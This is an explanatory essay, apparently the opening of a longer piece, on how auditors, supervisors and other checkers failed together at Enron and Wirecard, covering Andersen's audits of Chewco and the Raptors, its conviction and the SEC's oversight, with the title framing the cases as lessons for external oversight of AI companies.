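# Why auditors and supervisors failed together at Enron and Wirecard, and what it means for external oversight of AI

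## The outside checks on a company, and the two collapses in brief

Enron, an American energy trader, filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. Wirecard, a German company that processed card payments, filed for insolvency in June 2020. Both had published accounts that turned out to be badly wrong, even though a large audit firm, a public authority and many market professionals were watching each company. The two cases bear on how far outsiders can keep a powerful organisation honest, a question that now also applies to the companies building the most capable AI models.

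Companies need outside checks because shareholders and lenders mostly rely on managers to tell them what a company earns and owes. The law therefore requires a listed company, one whose shares trade on an exchange, to publish accounts, and requires someone outside the company to examine them. The outside checks are the auditor, the supervisor, the rating agencies and the equity analysts. A few journalists, short sellers and whistleblowers do some of the same work for their own reasons, though nobody appointed them.

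### What an audit opinion promises

The statutory auditor is the independent firm that the law requires to examine the accounts written by a company's managers and give an opinion on them. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for these audits, and its *AS 1000* (2024) sets out the general ones.

Every company wants an unqualified opinion, which is the auditor's statement, without reservation, that the accounts as a whole give a fair picture in all material respects. The word "material" excludes anything too small to sway a reasonable investor. The auditor offers only "reasonable assurance", which the PCAOB defines as a high but not absolute level of assurance. Audit risk is the risk that the auditor approves accounts that contain a material misstatement. The auditor has to reduce that risk to an "appropriately low level", but the PCAOB's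 standard, AS 1000, gives no figure for it. The International Federation of Accountants' *International Standard on Auditing 200* uses nearly the same words and attributes the lack of absolute assurance to the "inherent limitations" of an audit.

Some of those limitations follow from how auditors work. They can't examine every transaction of a company that has millions, so they check samples. If one invoice in a hundred is false, an auditor who draws 100 at random has about a 37% chance of drawing no false ones (0.99 to the power of 100). With 300 invoices, the chance falls to about 5%. Real samples lean towards large or risky items, so the true odds differ, but sampling always leaves some risk. The calculation also overstates the auditor's chance of detecting a false invoice, because she may not recognise one when she sees it, and a larger sample doesn't help much against a good forgery.

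Auditors therefore also ask outsiders. In a confirmation, the auditor writes to a bank or a customer and asks it to state directly how much it holds for the company or owes to it. This is good evidence because the company did not produce it, provided the reply really comes from the bank. The American rule on confirmations was more than thirty years old when the PCAOB replaced it. The old rule required auditors to confirm receivables, the money that customers owe, but not cash held by third parties. Most auditors confirmed such cash anyway, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Modernizes Audit Standard for Confirmation*, in which Erica Williams, then the board's chair, complains that the difference made no sense. The new standard, which appeared in the Federal Register (2023), requires auditors to confirm such cash or get reliable evidence by looking directly into an outside source's records.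 It applies to fiscal years ending on or after 15 June 2025. It would not have governed Wirecard, whose auditor worked under German and European rules.

Auditors are responsible for looking for fraud, but they have limited power to uncover it. The PCAOB requires reasonable assurance that the accounts are free of material misstatement, "whether due to error or fraud", and the American securities supervisor, the SEC, gives auditors a "gatekeeper role" in *The Auditor’s Responsibility for Fraud Detection*. Under AS 1000, they must assume neither that managers are honest nor that they are dishonest, and must not settle for evidence that is less than persuasive. But they cannot search an office or force a foreign bank to answer a letter. Britain's standard-setter, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), concedes an "unavoidable risk" that even a properly planned and performed audit will miss some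 material misstatements. It treats the problem as particularly serious with fraud, where somebody is working to deceive the auditor.

An unqualified opinion covers less than many investors probably assume, since it doesn't assess the managers' character or the company's prospects. The accountants' body ACCA points out in *Four lines of defence and assurance mapping* that external auditors see an organisation once a year and concentrate on its accounting systems, so they can know less about it than the people who work there all the time. Their main power is to refuse an opinion. An auditor who cannot get enough evidence must either disclaim an opinion, which means stating that it cannot give one, or withdraw from the job, and for a listed company either step comes close to a public warning.

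AS 1000 also requires the auditor to be independent "both in fact and in appearance". The test is whether a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would think the auditor capable of impartial judgment. In the United States today, a committee of the company's board hires the auditor. In Germany, the shareholders elect it on a proposal from the supervisory board, the body that oversees the managers. In both countries, the company under audit still pays the auditor. This is the company-pays model, in which a party chooses and pays its own checker.

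### Who else is watching

In 2002, after Enron had collapsed, Congress created the PCAOB to oversee American auditors. The board registers, inspects and disciplines audit firms and sets auditing standards, as the SEC (2026) noted when it appointed a new chairman and three new members. The new chairman had retired from EY, one of the largest audit firms, after forty years there. Few people understand large audits without having worked for a large audit firm, though the chairman's background may look too close to the industry the board oversees.

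Listed companies pay most of the PCAOB's costs. The SEC (2026) approved a PCAOB budget of $362.1 million for the year, of which $306.0 million is to come from a compulsory fee. Listed companies will pay $280.3 million of that, and brokers and dealers the rest. The law requires the PCAOB to keep its investigations confidential until a settlement or a final decision, and the SEC's chief accountant, in the National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026), accuses audit firms of dragging cases out for that reason. The SEC has since begun to build its own group for auditor misconduct. Germany's counterpart to the PCAOB is APAS, an office inside a federal agency.

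A supervisor is a public authority that monitors companies or markets and can order measures. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees what listed companies disclose. In Germany, the Federal Financial Supervisory Authority (BaFin) covers banks, insurers and securities markets. Supervisors read a selection of company accounts and act on suspicion, but they do not repeat the audit. In Germany until the end of 2021, a private panel called FREP reviewed accounts before BaFin could step in.

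Rating agencies grade the chance that a company will repay its debts. Equity analysts at banks and brokers tell investors whether to buy or sell its shares. Neither has any legal power over the company, but lenders and investors follow them closely, and a lower rating can raise the company's borrowing costs within hours.

| Checker | Who appoints it | Who pays it | What it may demand to see | What it can do |
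|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory auditor | A board committee (US); shareholders (Germany) | The company under audit | The company's books and managers' explanations | Sign, qualify or refuse the opinion; withdraw |
| Auditor's overseer (PCAOB) | The SEC | Mainly listed companies, through a fee | Audit firms' files | Inspect and discipline audit firms |
| Supervisor (SEC, BaFin) | The president with the Senate's consent (US); the federal government (Germany) | Congress votes the SEC's budget; supervised firms pay levies to BaFin | Documents and answers, under legal compulsion | Investigate, penalise, restrict trading, refer cases to prosecutors |
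| Rating agency | Usually the company that borrows | Usually the same company | Nothing by right; public filings and whatever managers share | Lower the rating |
| Equity analyst | A bank or broker | The employer's trading and investment-banking income | Nothing by right | Advise investors to sell |
| Journalist | A publisher | Readers and advertisers | Nothing by right; relies on sources and leaks | Publish |
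| Short seller | Nobody | Its own trades, if the price falls | Nothing by right | Bet against the shares and publish the reasons |
| Whistleblower | Nobody | Usually nobody | Nothing beyond what the job already shows | Tell the board, the supervisor or the press |

Checks further down the table soon lack the power to demand documents. A short seller, an investor who borrows shares and sells them hoping to buy them back at a lower price, has the clearest financial reason to look for fraud but no right to see the company's invoices. Whistleblowers may already have the evidence, but they need someone with authority to listen. Sherron Watkins, a vice president at Enron, wrote to its founder Kenneth Lay in August 2001 that the company could implode "in a wave of accounting scandals". The Levin Center's *Congress and the Enron Scandal* recounts that she met Lay to explain the problems and that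 Enron did nothing to curb its misleading accounting. Her letter stayed inside the company, where the first checks on any fraud are supposed to be.

### The three lines inside, and the lines outside

Companies often organize those inside checks using the three lines model. *The Three Lines of Defense in Effective Risk Management and Control* (2013), from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), describes the first line as the managers who run the business and own its risks. The second is the staff who oversee risk and compliance, whose independence is limited because they report mainly to management. The third is internal audit, which reports to the board and checks how well the other two work. The IIA (2026) replaced its earlier position paper on the model in July but kept the core structure, according to *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026).

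External auditors and regulators stand outside the company's own lines of defense. The 2013 paper says they can count as "additional lines of defense" when companies coordinate with them well, but that the risk information they gather is generally less extensive than what the inside lines cover. A later edition of the model shows why, since the IIA wants internal auditors to have unfettered access to people, resources and data, while outside providers give extra assurance because laws and regulations expect it or because managers and the board have asked for it. *The "four lines of defence model" for financial institutions* (2015), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, goes further for banks. It proposes giving supervisors and external auditors a defined place as a fourth line, in regular contact with internal audit, but warns that poor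 flows of information among these three could create new problems.

### Enron, October to December 2001

By 2001 Enron was the seventh-largest listed company in the United States, claiming assets of more than $60 billion and revenues of more than $100 billion. On 16 October 2001 it announced a large quarterly loss and a cut of $1.2 billion in shareholders' equity. On 22 October, amid news of an SEC investigation, its shares stood at $20, down from a high of $90 in August 2000. On 8 November Enron restated its accounts back to 1997. By 30 November a share cost 26 cents, and on 2 December the company filed for what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history. The Levin Center counts 25,000 employees who lost their jobs and 59,000 stockholders who lost virtually everything they had invested.

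### Wirecard, January 2019 to June 2020

Wirecard's collapse took much longer. The company joined the DAX, the index of Germany's largest listed companies, in September 2018. On 30 January 2019 the Financial Times published the first of that year's reports on suspected false accounting at Wirecard, and more followed in October. On 18 June 2020 Wirecard had to admit that €1.9 billion was missing from trust accounts in Asia. A week later it was insolvent, nearly 17 months after the January report. About 50,000 shareholders lost €24 billion, according to Kurier's *Milliarden-Betrug bei Wirecard*. That is close to the company's peak market value, so the figure probably includes large paper gains as well as money shareholders had invested. The criminal trial of the former chief executive, Markus Braun, and two other managers opened in Munich in December 2022 and had reached no verdict by mid-2026.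 Braun denies the charges and says he was the victim of a gang around a fugitive colleague, Jan Marsalek.

### Why several checks should have been enough

A system with several checkers relies on the idea that even mediocre ones should do well as a group if their misses are unrelated. For example, if four checkers look at the same company and each independently has a one in four chance of missing a given fraud, all four will miss it about once in 256 cases (1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4).

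Two collapses cannot show how often a company's outside checkers fail as a group, because few people hear of a fraud that an auditor stops in its first year. But in both cases the failure was strikingly broad. Senator Joe Lieberman, who chaired the inquiry into Enron's watchdogs, complained in the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee's *Report Reveals “Systemic and Catastrophic Failure” of Financial Oversight in Enron Case* (2002) that "virtually no one in the multi-layered, public private system" had seen the disaster coming or done anything to prevent it. He overstated it a little, since a few critics had spoken up in public, as others later did about Wirecard. The official checkers had more access and more power to act than those critics. The question is why they failed together, when having several of them was meant to let one catch what another missed.

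## Arthur Andersen and Enron's accounts

Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest audit firms, had audited Enron since the company's early days and gave its accounts an unqualified opinion year after year. No other outside checker saw as much of the company's books. Enron seems to have hidden a decisive fact from Andersen in one important deal, but in others Andersen's accountants knew the facts and helped design the structure. Giving auditors better evidence helps when the client has deceived them but does little when they worked on the deal themselves.

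Most of the detail comes from *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), written by a committee of Enron's own board. The committee reconstructed the deals in about three months from more than 430,000 pages of documents and interviews with more than 65 people, but it could not compel anyone to talk. Andrew Fastow, Enron's chief financial officer, declined to answer most questions. Andersen showed the committee only some of its working papers and made no knowledgeable staff available. The committee took its accounting advice from Deloitte & Touche, one of Andersen's competitors. The report therefore provides much stronger evidence about what Enron did than about what Andersen knew.

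### Profit before cash

Much of Enron's reported profit was an estimate. A company that agrees to supply gas for ten years would normally record the profit year by year, as it delivers the gas. Under mark-to-market accounting, the company estimates the whole contract's current value, records the gain at once and revises the figure every quarter. The SEC's staff had allowed Enron to use this method. The agency had no procedure for checking later how companies used such permissions, according to the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Financial Oversight of Enron* (2002).

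Suppose a contract should earn $10 million a year for ten years. At a discount rate of 8%, it is worth about $67 million today, so the company reports $67 million of profit at signing, even though the cash will arrive over ten years. If the managers then raise their forecast to $12 million a year, the value rises to about $80.5 million, and the company reports about $13 million more profit, again without receiving any cash. This method works well for assets that trade every day at a public price. For a long contract with no such price, the profit depends on the managers' own forecast, and the auditor is almost the only outsider who can challenge it.

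It also gave Enron a reason to keep growing, because a contract that produced most of its profit in the first year added little in the second.

A deal in Brazil shows how much Enron's accounts could differ from its actual business. Enron owned 65% of a company that was building a power plant at Cuiabá. In September 1999 it sold a 13% stake for $11.3 million to LJM1, one of two investment partnerships that Fastow ran with the board's permission while he was Enron's chief financial officer. Enron then said it no longer controlled the company, which allowed it to use mark-to-market accounting for part of a gas supply contract with the plant. Powers and colleagues put the resulting profit at $65 million in the second half of 1999, almost six times the price of the stake.

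The plant ran into serious technical and environmental trouble, yet in August 2001 Enron bought the stake back for $14.4 million. One Enron employee told the committee that Fastow had described a clear understanding that Enron would buy it back if no other buyer turned up. Another said Enron needed the board seat that came with the stake. If the first account is right, LJM1 never carried any risk and Enron should not have recorded the profit.

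Enron needed cash to build pipelines and broadband cables, and its paper profits didn't provide it. Borrowing more would have endangered the credit rating its trading business depended on, and issuing shares would have reduced its earnings per share. Enron therefore borrowed through separate legal entities.

### The 3% rule and Chewco

A special purpose entity is a separate legal vehicle set up for a narrow purpose. A company must normally consolidate any entity it controls, which means adding the entity's assets and debts to its own. In the 1990s, American accounting rules let a company leave out a special purpose entity if an independent owner controlled it and invested equity worth at least 3% of its assets. That equity had to stay at risk throughout, so money that somebody else had guaranteed did not count.

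The other 97% could be debt, even debt the company itself had guaranteed. The SEC's staff regarded 3% as the minimum and expected more where circumstances called for it.

Chewco failed this test by a wide margin. It grew out of JEDI, a partnership that Enron formed in 1993 with CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees. CalPERS put in $250 million in cash, and Enron put in the same amount in its own stock. Because the two partners controlled JEDI jointly, Enron left JEDI's debt off its balance sheet. In 1997 Enron wanted CalPERS to move into a larger partnership and agreed to buy out its share of JEDI for $383 million. Enron would have to consolidate JEDI unless a new independent partner took that share.

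Fastow first proposed to run the new partner, Chewco, himself. Enron's lawyers told him that Enron would then have to disclose his role to shareholders, so Michael Kopper, an employee who reported to him, took the job instead. Enron looked for outside investors and found none. By the end of December 1997, Chewco had this funding:

- $240 million borrowed from Barclays Bank, with a guarantee from Enron
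- $132 million advanced by JEDI itself
- $11.5 million described as equity

Three percent of $383 million is $11.49 million, so on paper Chewco just reached the minimum. But Kopper and a friend had supplied only about $125,000 of the equity. The other $11.4 million came from Barclays as "equity loans" to two shell companies above Chewco. The loans were labeled certificates, and the shells paid "yield" instead of interest, so that Barclays could treat the money as a loan while Enron treated it as equity. Powers and colleagues note that this was not unusual in such deals at the time.

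The arrangement failed because Barclays would not lend until it had $6.6 million in cash pledged to it in reserve accounts. Under a letter that Kopper and an Enron officer signed on 30 December 1997, JEDI supplied that cash as part of a $16.6 million payment to Chewco from the sale of one of its assets. So cash from Enron's own joint venture secured more than half of the supposedly independent investment. Even if the Barclays money counts as equity, at most $4.9 million was at risk, or about 1.3% of Chewco's capital. If it doesn't count, the only equity was the $125,000 from Kopper and his friend, about 0.03%.

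Because JEDI could stay off the books only if Chewco did, both should have been in Enron's accounts from November 1997. In November 2001 Enron put them there retroactively, with these results:

| Year | Net income first reported | Cut from consolidating Chewco and JEDI | Cut as a share of reported net income | Debt added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | $105 million | $28 million | 27% | $711 million |
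| 1998 | $703 million | $133 million | 19% | $561 million |
| 1999 | $893 million | $153 million | 17% | $685 million |
| 2000 | $979 million | $91 million | 9% | $628 million |

The correction removed $405 million of Enron's reported profit over the four years, about 15% of the total. The debt figures are balances for each year, so they can't be added up. Chewco was far from the largest omission. The Levin Center recounts a Senate finding that Enron's reported debt for 2000 would have risen from $10 billion to $14 billion if it had included bank loans disguised as energy trades.

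When Enron bought Chewco out in March 2001, Kopper and his friend ended up with about $10.5 million on their $125,000 investment.

### What Andersen missed in Chewco

Andersen reviewed the Chewco deal in 1997 and billed Enron $80,000 for the review. In December 2001, Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, told Congress that the firm had known that $11.4 million came from a large international bank and had concluded that the deal passed the 3% test. He said that nobody had told Andersen about the cash pledged to the bank.

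Some of the evidence supports him. Several Enron people who worked on the deal, including the officer who signed the letter, also claimed to have no memory of the pledge. Powers and colleagues found some evidence that in 2001 Enron labelled a $5.7 million item in the buyout "breakage costs" because the vague name was less likely to catch Andersen's attention. When Enron finally showed Andersen the papers in the autumn of 2001, Andersen agreed that Chewco had failed the test and sent Enron a notice of "possible illegal acts".

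But Andersen's working papers show that in 1997 it knew about the $16.6 million payment and traced the cash to JEDI's records. The money for the pledge came out of that payment. Andersen also knew that nearly all the equity came from a bank, and a bank that puts $11.4 million into a shell company will usually want security. A letter asking Barclays what security it held might well have settled the matter. Powers and colleagues could neither confirm nor disprove Andersen's account, so it is fairest to say that Andersen missed the problem at Chewco, though a more suspicious auditor would apparently have caught it.

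Andersen made a clearer mistake on a related deal. In 1999 Enron used a vehicle funded by LJM1 to offset possible losses on its shares in Rhythms NetConnections, an internet provider. Andersen concluded that the vehicle met the 3% rule, but Andersen's chief executive later admitted to Congress that the firm had been wrong. Correcting the error reduced Enron's profit by $95 million for 1999 and $8 million for 2000.

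The accounting for JEDI's Enron shares is harder to excuse, because nobody had hidden anything from Andersen. Companies generally may not count a rise in their own share price as income. JEDI owned 12 million Enron shares, and for years Enron recorded part of their rise as profit, including $126 million in the first quarter of 2000 alone. It used a formula that it had apparently worked out with Andersen in 1996. A year later the shares fell, and Enron's part of the loss would have been about $90 million. Enron left it out after talking to Andersen. According to Enron's accountants, Andersen reasoned that the company need not record losses on those shares because it was no longer recording gains. Powers and colleagues could not reconcile the two treatments.

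### The Raptors

The Raptors were four special purpose entities that Enron set up in 2000 to hide losses on its investments. Enron also marked to market its large stakes in young energy and technology companies, so a fall in their value would reduce its reported profit. The usual protection is a hedge, in which an outsider with enough money agrees, for a fee, to cover the loss. No outsider would take on Enron's stakes because they were too large and too hard to sell, so the Raptors agreed to cover the losses instead.

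Their money came mostly from Enron. Three of them held Enron stock or contracts to receive it, and the other held shares in New Power, the very company whose shares it was supposed to insure. If Enron's investments fell while its own shares stayed high, the Raptors could appear able to pay. If both fell, they could not. Notes taken at a meeting of the board's finance committee in May 2000 describe the scheme in nine words: "Does not transfer economic risk but transfers P&L volatility." (P&L is profit and loss.)

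Fastow's second partnership, LJM2, supplied each Raptor with $30 million in outside equity. Under an unwritten understanding, no Raptor would hedge anything until LJM2 had received its first payout, about $41 million from each of three Raptors and $39.5 million from the fourth. LJM2, the supposedly independent investor, therefore had its money back with a profit before a Raptor took on any risk. Fastow told LJM2's investors in April 2001 that their return did not depend on how the hedges performed.

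By March 2001 both Enron's stock and the investments the Raptors hedged were falling, and Enron faced a charge of $504 million because two of the Raptors could not pay. Enron pooled the four Raptors and promised them more of its stock, which cut the charge to $36.6 million. Powers and colleagues calculate that without the Raptors, Enron's pre-tax earnings for the five quarters to September 2001 would have been $429 million, rather than the roughly $1.5 billion it reported excluding the charge for closing the Raptors down. In the last quarter of 2000, Enron would have reported a loss of $176 million instead of a profit of $286 million.

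The Raptors also caused the shareholders' equity error. When a company issues shares in exchange for a promise to pay, it hasn't received anything yet, so the rules require it to subtract the unpaid promise from shareholders' equity. Enron instead counted the promises as assets and raised its equity by the same amount, $172 million in 2000 and $828 million in March 2001, which overstated its equity by $1 billion. Accountants at Enron and Andersen found the error in August 2001. They first decided that it was not material and that Enron need not restate its earlier accounts. The $1.2 billion cut in equity that Enron announced on 16 October 2001 consisted of the $1 billion correction and about $200 million from closing the Raptors down.

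Andersen can't say that Enron hid the workings of the Raptors from it. Its accountants worked on them from the first design to the final closure and charged about $1.3 million for it. Powers and colleagues saw "no question" that the accountants were in a position to understand all the critical features. Andersen did sometimes push back. It made Enron repeat the 3% calculation for each new transaction, and in September 2001 it insisted on the equity correction and on less favorable values when the Raptors closed. Enron got around the repeated calculation by dating a batch of deals 3 August 2000, although it had agreed many of them only in mid-September. Shares in Avici Systems, one of the companies it was hedging, had peaked on 3 August, and choosing that date let Enron offset a loss of nearly $75 million.

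Andersen's review should have been one check among several, but its approval also gave others a reason to relax theirs. When Enron's finance staff presented the first Raptor deal to the finance committee, they listed "accounting scrutiny" as a risk and Andersen's review as the safeguard. The directors heard that Andersen was "comfortable" and voted in favour.

### Fees, and the argument over keeping the client

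Enron paid Andersen about $52 million for 2000, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Advice on Chewco and the LJM partnerships brought in only a small part of Andersen's income from Enron, $5.7 million from 1997 to 2001, but the firm later had to audit the deals it had advised on. Andersen had also taken over much of Enron's internal audit in the 1990s. In terms of the three lines model, it served as both the third line inside the company and the first check outside it, so if it misjudged a deal in one role, it was unlikely to catch the mistake in the other.

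According to the Levin Center, Senate investigators found that Enron's board knew about Andersen's double role and approved it. Arthur Levitt, who chaired the SEC until early 2001, complained to the Senate about auditors "more occupied with selling other services and making clients happy" than with finding problems.

Enron's fees gave Andersen's Houston office a stronger motive than they gave the firm as a whole. Andersen took in more than $9 billion a year, and roughly half a percent of that came from Enron, a poor reason to risk the firm. But David Duncan, the partner in charge of the Enron audit, and his colleagues in Houston made the daily decisions, and Enron was their office's biggest client and the basis of Duncan's career. Fees for non-audit work can't be the only cause of Andersen's conduct, because an auditor paid solely for the audit would still have had $25 million to lose.

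In early February 2001, senior Andersen partners met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client. According to an internal email that Congress later published, they were worried about Enron's reliance on one-off deals to reach its profit targets, Fastow's conflict of interest and his earnings from LJM, and how little the notes to the accounts explained. The email also mentions that fees from Enron might reach $100 million a year. The partners decided to keep Enron, on the grounds that they had the right people and procedures to manage the risk.

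A week after the email, Duncan told the board's audit committee that Andersen had reviewed the disclosures about these deals for adequacy and would issue an unqualified opinion. Powers and colleagues fault Andersen for not passing on its partners' serious reservations. The directors had some warning, since the Levin Center reports that Andersen had told them Enron used high-risk accounting. But that general warning was much weaker than the news that Andersen had just debated whether to drop Enron as a client, and the audit committee was the body that most needed to hear about that debate.

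Carl Bass gave the clearest internal warning. He was a member of Andersen's Professional Standards Group, which ruled on difficult accounting questions, and from 1999 he objected to the accounting for several of Enron's deals. Andersen allowed the partners in charge of a client to overrule the group, and Duncan's team did so. Enron's accounting managers complained about Bass, and in March 2001 Andersen took him off Enron matters.

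The files also misrepresented what the specialists had advised. In December 2000 Enron wanted the stronger Raptors to guarantee the weaker ones temporarily so that it could avoid recording a loss at year end. Duncan's team wrote in a memo dated 28 December that it had consulted two partners in Chicago, and the deal went ahead. Powers and colleagues found a second version, dated 12 October 2001, which states that the partners had advised that the guarantee was *not* an acceptable way to avoid the loss. Four days later Enron announced its charge and the cut in equity.

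### Andersen's defence

Andersen rejected the board committee's findings on the day they became public. Its spokesman called them "extremely self-serving" and said Enron's board had handpicked the committee, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Internal Report Cites Extensive Abuse at Enron*. He repeated that Enron had withheld vital information about Chewco. He also claimed that the committee had rebuffed Andersen's attempts to explain its work, which is hard to reconcile with the committee's statement that Andersen would not let it interview anyone.

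The complaint about bias has some merit. Herbert Winokur, one of the three authors, had chaired the finance committee that recommended several of the deals, and the conclusion that the board had "reasonably relied" on Andersen suited the directors. But Winokur took no part in the passages that judge the board, and those passages find that the directors failed in their oversight duties.

A court-appointed investigator with wider powers reached a similar view of Andersen. Batson (2003), in *Final Report of Neal Batson, Court-Appointed Examiner*, found enough evidence for a jury to conclude that Andersen had been professionally negligent and that it had aided and abetted Enron officers who used special purpose entities to manipulate the accounts. The Los Angeles Times' *Enron Examiner Says Lay Is Liable* overstated this as a finding that the accountants "should be held liable". Batson asked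 only whether a claim was strong enough to go before a jury, even if there was evidence on the other side. He also noted that Andersen had a serious legal defense because Enron's own officers took part in the wrongdoing. A court might treat their acts as Enron's and bar or reduce any claim that Enron brought against its auditor.

### The shredding, the conviction and the reversal

No criminal court ever ruled on the quality of Andersen's audits. The prosecution was about documents.

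On 12 October 2001 Nancy Temple, a lawyer at Andersen, emailed a reminder of the firm's document policy. The policy required staff to keep final audit papers and discard drafts and notes, but to destroy nothing once litigation was threatened. On 23 October, the day after Enron disclosed the SEC's inquiry, Duncan told his team to follow the policy. The Houston staff then shredded paper and deleted emails in large quantities. They stopped on 9 November, the day after the SEC subpoenaed Andersen for documents. Andersen disclosed the destruction in January 2002 and fired Duncan, who pleaded guilty to obstruction that April and testified against the firm.

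Prosecutors charged Andersen with obstruction in March 2002 under a law that made it a crime to "corruptly persuade" others to destroy or withhold documents to keep them from an official proceeding. Andersen argued that its staff had followed an ordinary document policy before any subpoena arrived. A Houston jury convicted the firm on 15 June after a long deliberation. Jurors said afterwards that an edited memo had persuaded them more than the shredding. In it, Duncan had recorded his warning to Enron that the word "non-recurring" in its October earnings release might mislead investors, and Temple had suggested removing language implying that Andersen considered the release misleading.

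The court fined Andersen $500,000 and sentenced it to five years' probation, but the firm was already finished. Clients had been leaving since the indictment, and a firm with a felony conviction could not go on auditing listed companies. Andersen gave up that work at the end of August 2002. Most of the people who lost their jobs, 28,000 by the Levin Center's count, had never worked on Enron.

On 31 May 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the trial judge had defined the crime too loosely for the jury. She had told jurors they could convict even if Andersen honestly believed its conduct was lawful, but the Court held that "knowingly" and "corruptly" require awareness of doing wrong. She had also not required them to link the destruction of documents to any particular proceeding that Andersen had in mind. The justices noted that a manager does nothing wrong merely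 by telling staff to follow a valid document policy, even though such policies exist partly to keep information from others.

The Court sent the case back without finding Andersen innocent. A jury with correct instructions might have convicted the firm again, but prosecutors chose not to retry it. The ruling did not address Andersen's accounting, since nobody had charged the firm over Chewco, the Raptors or its audit opinions. By then Congress had passed a broader ban on destroying documents in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, so the decision offered little protection to auditors who might shred papers later. It also did little for Andersen, which had about 200 employees left, who were mostly dealing with lawsuits and winding up the business.

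## The SEC's oversight of Enron before 2001

The SEC never audited Enron. When Congress wrote the securities laws in 1933, some senators wanted government auditors to inspect company accounts. The accounting profession argued that the market was too big and complex for that, and Congress left the work to private firms. The SEC therefore relied on Andersen to check Enron's numbers. The SEC itself read some of what Enron published and decided when the company could depart from the usual rules. It granted most of Enron's requests to do so, and it did not review the company's annual reports after the 1997 one.

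The fullest account of the SEC's oversight comes from the staff of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, who questioned the agency for much of 2002 and found no willful misconduct. In the decade before Enron's collapse, the SEC opened only one investigation involving the company. It concerned what a wind farm affiliate told investors about the year 2000 computer problem, and the SEC closed it after five months, once the affiliate had changed its wording.

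### The letter of January 1992

In June 1991 Enron told the SEC's chief accountant that its new gas-trading subsidiary, Enron Gas Services, intended to use mark-to-market accounting, which records a contract's whole expected profit at signing. Pipeline companies rarely used this method, but Enron argued that the subsidiary was really a commodity trader and enclosed supporting letters from Andersen and Ernst & Young. At least eight letters and two meetings followed. Jeffrey Skilling, who ran the subsidiary and later became Enron's chief executive, took part in the talks.

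The SEC's staff at one point suggested that Enron publish mark-to-market results alongside its traditional accounts until they knew how reliable the estimates were. Enron resisted, claiming that the profits would come from "known spreads and balanced positions" and would not depend much on subjective judgment. On 30 January 1992 the staff wrote that they would not object to Enron's use of mark-to-market accounting. They cited Enron's promises to use market prices where these existed and otherwise objective data such as actual bids, and to let its auditors verify the results.

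The SEC also had a defensible reason to agree to Enron's use of mark-to-market accounting. In the savings and loan crisis of the late 1980s, American lenders had hidden losses by keeping bad investments on their books at original cost. Mark-to-market accounting would have exposed those losses.

The SEC staff's letter approved the new method from the first quarter of 1992, but within two weeks, on 11 February, Enron replied that it would start with 1991 instead and that the effect on that year's earnings was not material. The SEC apparently never answered. Unnamed former employees later told the press that two large contracts had significantly raised Enron's reported results in late 1991, which, if true, would make its claim that the effect was not material false.

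Enron then extended the method to other subsidiaries, including Enron Energy Services, which sold long, complicated energy contracts to big commercial customers. The value of these contracts depended on guesses about future gas prices and the pace of deregulation, and employees earned bonuses on the full estimated value of each deal. By 2000, more than half of Enron's $1.41 billion in pre-tax profit came from trading profits that it expected to earn only in future years. Enron told investors that the valuations reflected "management's best estimate".

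Nobody at the SEC checked whether Enron was keeping its promises. Neither the chief accountant's office, which had written the letter, nor the division that read Enron's reports tried to find out whether Andersen had tested the valuation models. The committee's staff thought the conditions were right and that the abuses might not have happened if Enron had met them. But Andersen would still have had to verify the models, and by then it was approving much worse practices.

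### The exemptions

Enron also needed relief from two older laws. One was the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935, which confined each owner of gas or electric utilities to one connected system, barred it from most unrelated businesses and required the SEC to review its new issues of securities. Congress had passed the act because the large utility groups of the 1920s had hidden unsound finances inside pyramids of companies. Enron, with its trading desks and foreign power plants, could not have operated under these limits.

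In a January 1994 letter, the SEC's staff agreed to take no action if an Enron subsidiary bought and resold electricity without registering as a utility. The question was whether a trader's contracts and books counted as "facilities" for distributing electricity. Enron was the first power trader to seek a letter on this question, and 20 other companies later received similar ones. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale power sales, had already decided that contracts and books did count as facilities under a companion law.

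In 1997 Enron bought Portland General Electric, an Oregon utility. Enron reincorporated in Oregon and claimed an exemption for holding companies whose utilities operate in one state. Under a 1937 SEC interpretation, Enron's other businesses around the world did not affect its eligibility.

Enron risked falling under the Investment Company Act of 1940, a law written for businesses such as mutual funds, because it held minority stakes in many foreign power plants and pipelines. The law applies to a company when investment securities exceed 40% of its assets, and such stakes could count towards that limit. Enron asked Congress for an exemption and failed, but a House committee urged the SEC to grant one administratively, and the SEC did so in March 1997. One condition was that Enron must not present itself as a business that invests or trades in securities. Over the next few years Enron increasingly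 became a trading company, but the SEC never checked whether it still qualified for the exemption.

These exemptions probably did less harm than they seem to have. The committee's staff thought the decisions were defensible and that Enron would have restructured to avoid the laws if the SEC had refused them.

The handling of a later application is harder to defend. In April 2000 Enron applied for another exemption from the 1935 law, although it already had one. Under FERC's rules, Enron's wind farms could keep certain economic benefits as long as this application was pending. The SEC had still not ruled in October 2002, ten months after the bankruptcy. Officials at each agency told the Senate investigators that the other agency was responsible for judging whether the application was in good faith. The two agencies never discussed the application, and only FERC had a description of Enron's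 1997 sale of a stake in the wind farms to an entity that Fastow and Kopper allegedly controlled.

### How the SEC chose what to read

The SEC (2002) told Congress that it believed its staff had reviewed nearly all company filings until 1980. The number of companies and share offerings then grew too large for this, and the agency switched to "selective review", in which staff first screened filings to decide which to review. Offerings and mergers had priority because many could not go ahead without SEC action, and staff reviewed every initial public offering, a company's first sale of shares to the public. Staff reviewed annual reports only in the time left over, and did not even screen many of them.

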